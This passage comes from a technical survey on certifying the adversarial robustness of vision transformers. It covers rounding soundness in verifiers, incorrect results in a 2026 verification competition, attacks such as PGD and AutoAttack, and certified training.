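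Methods that use a convex solver need a different safeguard, because the solver may stop slightly on the wrong side of the optimum. Suppose we maximise x subject to 3x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A solver might return 0.333, which is below the true maximum of 1/3 and so is not an upper bound. Solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, which for 3x ≤ 1 might be 0.333. Multiplying both sides by 0.333 gives 0.999x ≤ 0.333. The remaining 0.001x is at most 0.001 because x ≤ 1, so x ≤ 0.334. A less accurate multiplier would give a looser but still valid bound. Ataei's safe bounds for attention heads rely on the same principle, called weak duality.

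Verifiers for transformers differ in how they treat rounding:

| Verifier | Treatment of rounding |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, including GenBaB | Assumes exact arithmetic in the network and in the verifier |
| NeuralSAT | Assumes exact arithmetic in both |
| PyRAT | Interval arithmetic with outward rounding; sound in floating point on ordinary processors |
| Vertex-CROWN | Ordinary floating point for the main results; separate interval checks of the softmax step |
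| Ataei's moment relaxation | Safe dual bound with a rounding allowance, for one attention head |

PyRAT can use a graphics processor for speed, and it competed in 2026 on a machine that had one, so its 70 vision transformer proofs may lack the guarantee it gives on ordinary processors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their soundness theorems concern real arithmetic. Rounding is a particular concern for verifiers that stop as soon as a bound turns positive, because the final bound may be barely above zero.

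### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Rounding also complicates the judging of verifiers. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. If a region ends at 0.5 and the network changes its answer at 0.50001, one tool could prove the property, another could submit 0.50001 as a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

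Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule for 2026. The input must now lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed software version. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and can disprove another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot disprove another tool's proof. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so borderline cases still depend on the software version.

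Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer:

| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers include invalid and missing counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes the tool's errors to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. One benchmark of sentence classifiers accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's errors and 54 of nnenum's. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases with one error, and Vibecheck solved 3,108 with none.

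The vision transformer benchmark produced no recorded errors, but its filtering left few images that could expose one. Both of SobolBox's errors and 18 of Agate's came from a benchmark of image generators that includes vision transformers, so some of these errors may involve attention.

### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids this problem because its designers know where the counterexamples are. The full benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, including those in the two small vision transformers described earlier. Zhou and colleagues added an equal number of cases without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume every case was false.

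In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every case in the vision transformer benchmark, but the organisers later found these results unsound. The exact cause is unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect its connection to an external solver. ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 resembles Marabou's 2023 result.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no false claims on the two transformers. On two convolutional networks with average pooling, however, α,β-CROWN in its usual mode "verified" all ten cases with a hidden counterexample, and so did NeuralSAT. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width and silently computed wrong bounds when it didn't. The developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers that agree may therefore share the same error, and Vertex-CROWN's experiments also rely on auto_LiRPA.

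The competition has used its own versions of SoundnessBench, which contain no transformers. In 2025 every case had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. The 2026 version also included provable cases. Five tools each proved 14 of these. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

### Proofs that another program can check

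Some verifiers output a proof of each result for a separate program to check, so users need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that this works only for particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Murray used the proof checker Rocq to verify the theorem behind the corrected margin check, but the Python program that computes the certificates is unverified. Tobler and colleagues verified both their theorem and their program, but the program still issued false certificates because the theorem assumed a network that computes without rounding.

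## Certified robustness compared with robustness under attack

The share of images that a sound verifier certifies usually understates a network's robustness, because the verifier leaves some robust images unproved, while the share that survives an attack overstates it, because the attack misses some counterexamples. The difference between the two is the share of images whose robustness is still unknown.

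### How PGD and AutoAttack search

PGD, the most common attack, starts at a random point in the perturbation region and takes small steps downhill on the margin. In an ℓ∞ region, each step is

x ← clip(x − η·sign(∇m(x))),

where the gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each colour value, and η is the step size. Every colour value moves by η in the direction that lowers the margin, and the clip function moves any value that has left the region back to its edge. In an ℓ2 region, the step follows the gradient itself, and a point outside the ball moves straight back towards the original image until it reaches the surface. Many implementations raise the training loss instead of lowering the margin, which has a similar effect.

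The gradient describes only the slope at the current point, so PGD can stop in the wrong valley. Take one input x between −1 and 1 with the margin

m = 0.28 + x⁴ − x² + 0.1x.

This function has two valleys, one at x = 0.68 with a margin of 0.10 and one at x = −0.73 with a margin of −0.04, which is a misclassification. With small enough steps, every search that starts to the right of x = 0.05, nearly half of all starting points, ends in the harmless valley. Ten random starts would all miss the counterexample only about once in 1,700 tries. In an image with thousands of colour values, the harmful valley can be so small that even 1,000 starts miss it, as the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench showed.

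AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Menon and colleagues describe two of the four as versions of PGD that need no hand-picked step size. One version raises the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient nearly vanishes when the correct class leads by a wide margin, and rounding can then erase it. The other version uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to square areas of the image, keeping those that help.

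A weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. On CIFAR-100, Yudin and colleagues' ordinarily trained ViT-Base classified 27.5% of images correctly under four steps of PGD but only 2.1% under AutoAttack with ten steps.

Attacks can also expose a faulty verifier, since no sound method can certify an image that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Shi and colleagues noticed such a conflict in published results for the verifier Marabou. The results listed 96 of 100 MNIST images as certified, but only 92 of the 100 were still classified correctly under PGD, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong.

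### Which results can be compared

The table below lists certified results and results under attack. Menon and colleagues report the figures for LipShiFT and the convolutional network CHORD LiResNet, and Ladner and colleagues report those for CNN-7, also a convolutional network. Rows with the same letter share a dataset and a norm, and their percentages are of unfiltered test images. Rows with a dash are not comparable with any other row.

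| Group | Classifier | Size | Dataset | Norm, ε | Guarantee | Certified | Under attack | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CHORD LiResNet, convolutional | 49 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.141 | deterministic | 78.1% | 82.3% (AutoAttack) | all test images |
| A | LipShiFT, no attention | 49 million | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.141 | deterministic, doubtful | 65.2% | 66.5% (AutoAttack) | all test images |
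| A | CertViT, L2 attention | about 4 million | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.141 | deterministic, doubtful | 33.1% | 42.7% (PGD) | all test images |
| A | LoFAST, dot-product attention | 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.1 | deterministic | 3.0% | – | 1,000 test images |
| B | CertViT, ViT-T/16 | 12 layers | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.141 | deterministic, doubtful | 21.7% | 32.4% (PGD) | all test images |
| B | Denoiser with BEiT-large | 857 million | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 99.9% confidence, voting classifier | 71.1% | – | 1,000 test images |
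| C | CNN-7, convolutional | 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | deterministic | 66.0% | – | all test images |
| C | CNN-7, convolutional | 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | deterministic | 35.5% | – | all test images |
| – | Largest MNIST attention network, GenBaB | 1 attention layer | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.02 | deterministic | 46.4% | 96.4% (PGD) | 500 test images |
| – | Four vision transformers, GenBaB | 1 or 2 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | deterministic | 80.7% | 100% by selection | 300 filtered images |
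| – | Two competition transformers, α,β-CROWN | 68,000 to 76,000 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | deterministic | 61.5% | 100% by selection | 200 filtered images |

When the radii in a group differ, the results can be compared in only one direction, because a certificate for a larger radius also covers a smaller one. CertViT's certificates for a radius of 0.141 also hold at 0.1, so it certifies at least 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images at the radius where LoFAST certifies 3.0%. The guarantees behind the figures in group B also differ.

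Groups A and C cannot be compared although both use CIFAR-10, because neither the ℓ2 ball nor the ℓ∞ box contains the other.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is smallest for networks trained using the certificate. LipShiFT has a certified accuracy of 65.2% and an accuracy under attack of 66.5%, so if its certificates are valid, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The gap is wider for two other networks in the comparison by Menon and colleagues, both convolutional. SLL has a certified accuracy of 65.8% and an accuracy of 70.3% under AutoAttack. For CPL, the figures are 64.4% and 71.3%.

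### The largest transformer with a deterministic certificate

The six-layer network that Havens and colleagues certified with LoFAST is probably the largest image classifier with both softmax dot-product attention and a deterministic certificate. Its tokens have 384 entries, so its query, key, value and output matrices alone hold about 3.5 million parameters if they have the usual size. The text recogniser of Shao and colleagues has about 700,000 parameters in total, and ViT-Base has 86 million. The LoFAST certificates depend on a modified normalisation and on limits on the weights.

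Two other kinds of model nearly qualify. CertViT's network for Tiny ImageNet has roughly 9 million parameters, but it scores tokens by distance and its bounds may be invalid. Smoothed vision transformers and PatchCleanser give deterministic guarantees against adversarial patches with networks of ordinary size, but the guarantees cover a voting procedure.

Proofs are possible even for some large networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, in the 2026 competition. The benchmark's perturbations affect anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, so some of these proofs cover very small regions.

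### Time limits and attacks

A longer time limit helps only methods that can keep refining their bounds, such as branch-and-bound. With more time, α,β-CROWN would probably resolve some of the 77 transformer cases it left undecided in the competition.

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on MNIST networks without attention, using the first 100 test images. On a nine-layer network with sigmoid activations, 92 images withstood PGD, and the verifier certified 62 of them both with and without splitting. They explain that the initial bounds on the remaining images are typically too loose for splitting to help.

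A weak attack also widens the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because it leaves the second figure too high. CertViT measures accuracy under attack with PGD alone, and a stronger attack could lower its 42.7% on CIFAR-10. The 10-point gap between that figure and its certified accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to the Lipschitz bound.

Even with a good attack, the gap between the margin it reaches and the certified lower bound can be wide in cases that no verifier could prove robust. In the random score problems of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, adding the average gap to the average lower bound gives the average margin that the attack reached. With 4 tokens, that margin was 0.25 and the Vertex-Softmax bound was −0.20. With 128 tokens, the margin was 0.01 and the bound was −0.53. The true minimum margin cannot be higher than the attack's result, so many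 of the 128-token problems probably have no positive margin to prove.

### Splitting the slack into its parts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured where the remaining looseness comes from once the softmax is solved exactly. They used tiny artificial attention problems with only two inputs, so a dense grid of points could locate the true minimum closely. They then added the verifier's simplifications and recorded how far each lowered the bound. These are the averages at ε = 0.2:

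| Problem | Scores treated as independent | Values replaced by lower bounds | Rows minimised separately | Layers after attention | Total slack | Already removed by exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of attention | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 | 0.048 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 | 0.168 |
| Attention followed by ReLUs | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 | – |

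In the problem with one row, the scores and values depend on the same two inputs, but the verifier ignores this dependence in two steps. It first lets every score vary freely within its interval, which lowers the bound by 0.048. It then replaces each value with the lowest number it can reach, whatever the scores are, which lowers the bound by another 0.157. The values account for about three quarters of the total reduction of 0.205.

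The last column shows how much looser the bound would be with the curved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues instead of the exact solution. That total does not include it. For the single row, the slack would be 0.205 + 0.048 = 0.253 with the curved bounds, so solving the softmax exactly removes 19% of it. With two rows and a residual connection, the exact solution removes 31%.

In the problem with two rows, 40% of the slack comes from minimising each row separately. With ReLUs after the attention, all the measured slack comes from bounding those later layers. This is consistent with Vertex-CROWN's smaller gains on networks with a feed-forward block. The grid may miss the exact minimum, and the problems are far smaller than any trained network, so the proportions are only a guide to what happens in practice.

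### Training a network to be certified

Networks with the same accuracy and true robustness can differ greatly in how easy they are to certify. For example, a network that computes 0.5x and one that computes x − 0.5x have identical outputs, so an attack affects them equally, but interval bounds are three times as wide for the second.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on images altered by PGD. This makes a network more robust but does not directly train it to be easier to verify. Certified training does so by including a verifier's bound in the loss. Interval bounds are usually used because they take little compute and are differentiable with respect to the weights.

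The convolutional networks in the competition's certified-training benchmark used a method called MTL-IBP, which mixes the two losses:

(1 − α)·(loss on the attacked image) + α·(loss computed from interval bounds).

Suppose there are two classes, the attack reaches a margin of 0.4, and the interval bound is −0.5. With the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), the attack and interval terms are 0.51 and 0.97, so for α = 0.5 the total is 0.74. Training can reduce this total by raising the attacked margin or by narrowing the intervals. If α is too large, training keeps the intervals narrow but lowers accuracy.

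Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, including the two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
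| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, the robust accuracy of these networks is almost fully known. If every other image received a definite verdict, the ordinary CNN-7 is robust on between 35.5% and 36.8% of test images. It classifies a further 20% correctly but has a counterexample for each, compared with 11% at 2/255. A better verifier could therefore hardly raise the certified accuracy at 8/255. That accuracy is low because the network lost 26 points of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness at the larger radius and is still easy to fool on many images.

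At 2/255, the limit is partly computing time. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases ran out of time, nearly half of them on the wide CIFAR-10 network. Ladner and colleagues conclude that complete verification is becoming the bottleneck, because better training is of limited practical use if the proofs can't be finished.

### Certified training for vision transformers

Few published studies apply this kind of training to vision transformers. The clearest example is the three-layer network in the competition, whose training loss includes interval bounds with a weight of only 0.01. It is slightly more accurate than the two-layer network, which was trained without interval bounds, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the interval loss.

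Interval bounds may be a poor training signal for attention. In the 2020 tests on text transformers, the radius that interval bounds could certify shrank sharply with each added layer. But those networks weren't trained to keep the intervals narrow, so the result doesn't show that a transformer trained to do so would have the same problem.

Menon and colleagues used Lipschitz bounds for certified training of LipShiFT, a network that processes images as patches but has no attention. They raised the training radius gradually from zero, reaching 36/255 about two thirds of the way through. Certified accuracy rose as model size increased from 21 million to 195 million parameters, although the two largest networks had not converged after 800 passes through the data.

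### Attention or training?

Certified accuracy is much lower for transformers with attention than for convolutional networks, and loose bounds cannot be the only reason. The competition's transformers classify at most 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any perturbation, so even a perfect verifier could not raise their certified accuracy to the 66.0% that CNN-7 reaches at twice their test radius. Verifiers do contribute indirectly, because these transformers are so small as a result of verifiers' limits.

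Networks without attention can also have a wide gap if they are not trained for certification. Shi and colleagues tested eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. On a nine-layer tanh network, GenBaB certified 59 of the first 100 images at ε = 0.006, while 96 withstood PGD. The gap on the other seven networks ranged from 5 to 30 images. They suggest that splitting may have helped so little on some of the networks because they were not trained for robustness.

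The same researchers also trained several kinds of CIFAR-10 network adversarially at 1/255 and applied the same filter to the test images. GenBaB then certified these shares of the hard images that withstood PGD:

| Network | Certification rate |
|---|---|
| Four vision transformers | 73% to 90% |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 units | 82% |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 units | 39% |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 units | 24% |
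| Two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network | 14% and 20% |

Under the same training, the transformers were among the easier networks to certify. They had an advantage because their feed-forward blocks use ReLUs, while the other networks in the table have only smooth nonlinearities. The filter also leaves a different set of hard images for each network. Still, these results suggest that attention alone does not make a small network impossible to certify at this radius.

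The evidence against attention is stronger for wider regions. The largest MNIST attention network was adversarially trained, yet at a radius of 0.02, half of all test images withstood PGD but were not certified. Two of the losses in the slack measurements, those from independent scores and from separate values, are also specific to attention. No efficient method can remove such losses in every case.

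At 1/255, the shortfall seems to come mainly from small, inaccurate networks and from training that doesn't aim at certification. At larger radii, attention probably adds substantially to the shortfall, but nobody yet knows by how much. A direct test would be to train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size with the same certified loss, then run the same verifier on both, using the full test set. The competition's three-layer transformer comes closest to the transformer half of this test, but its published results cover only 100 filtered images.
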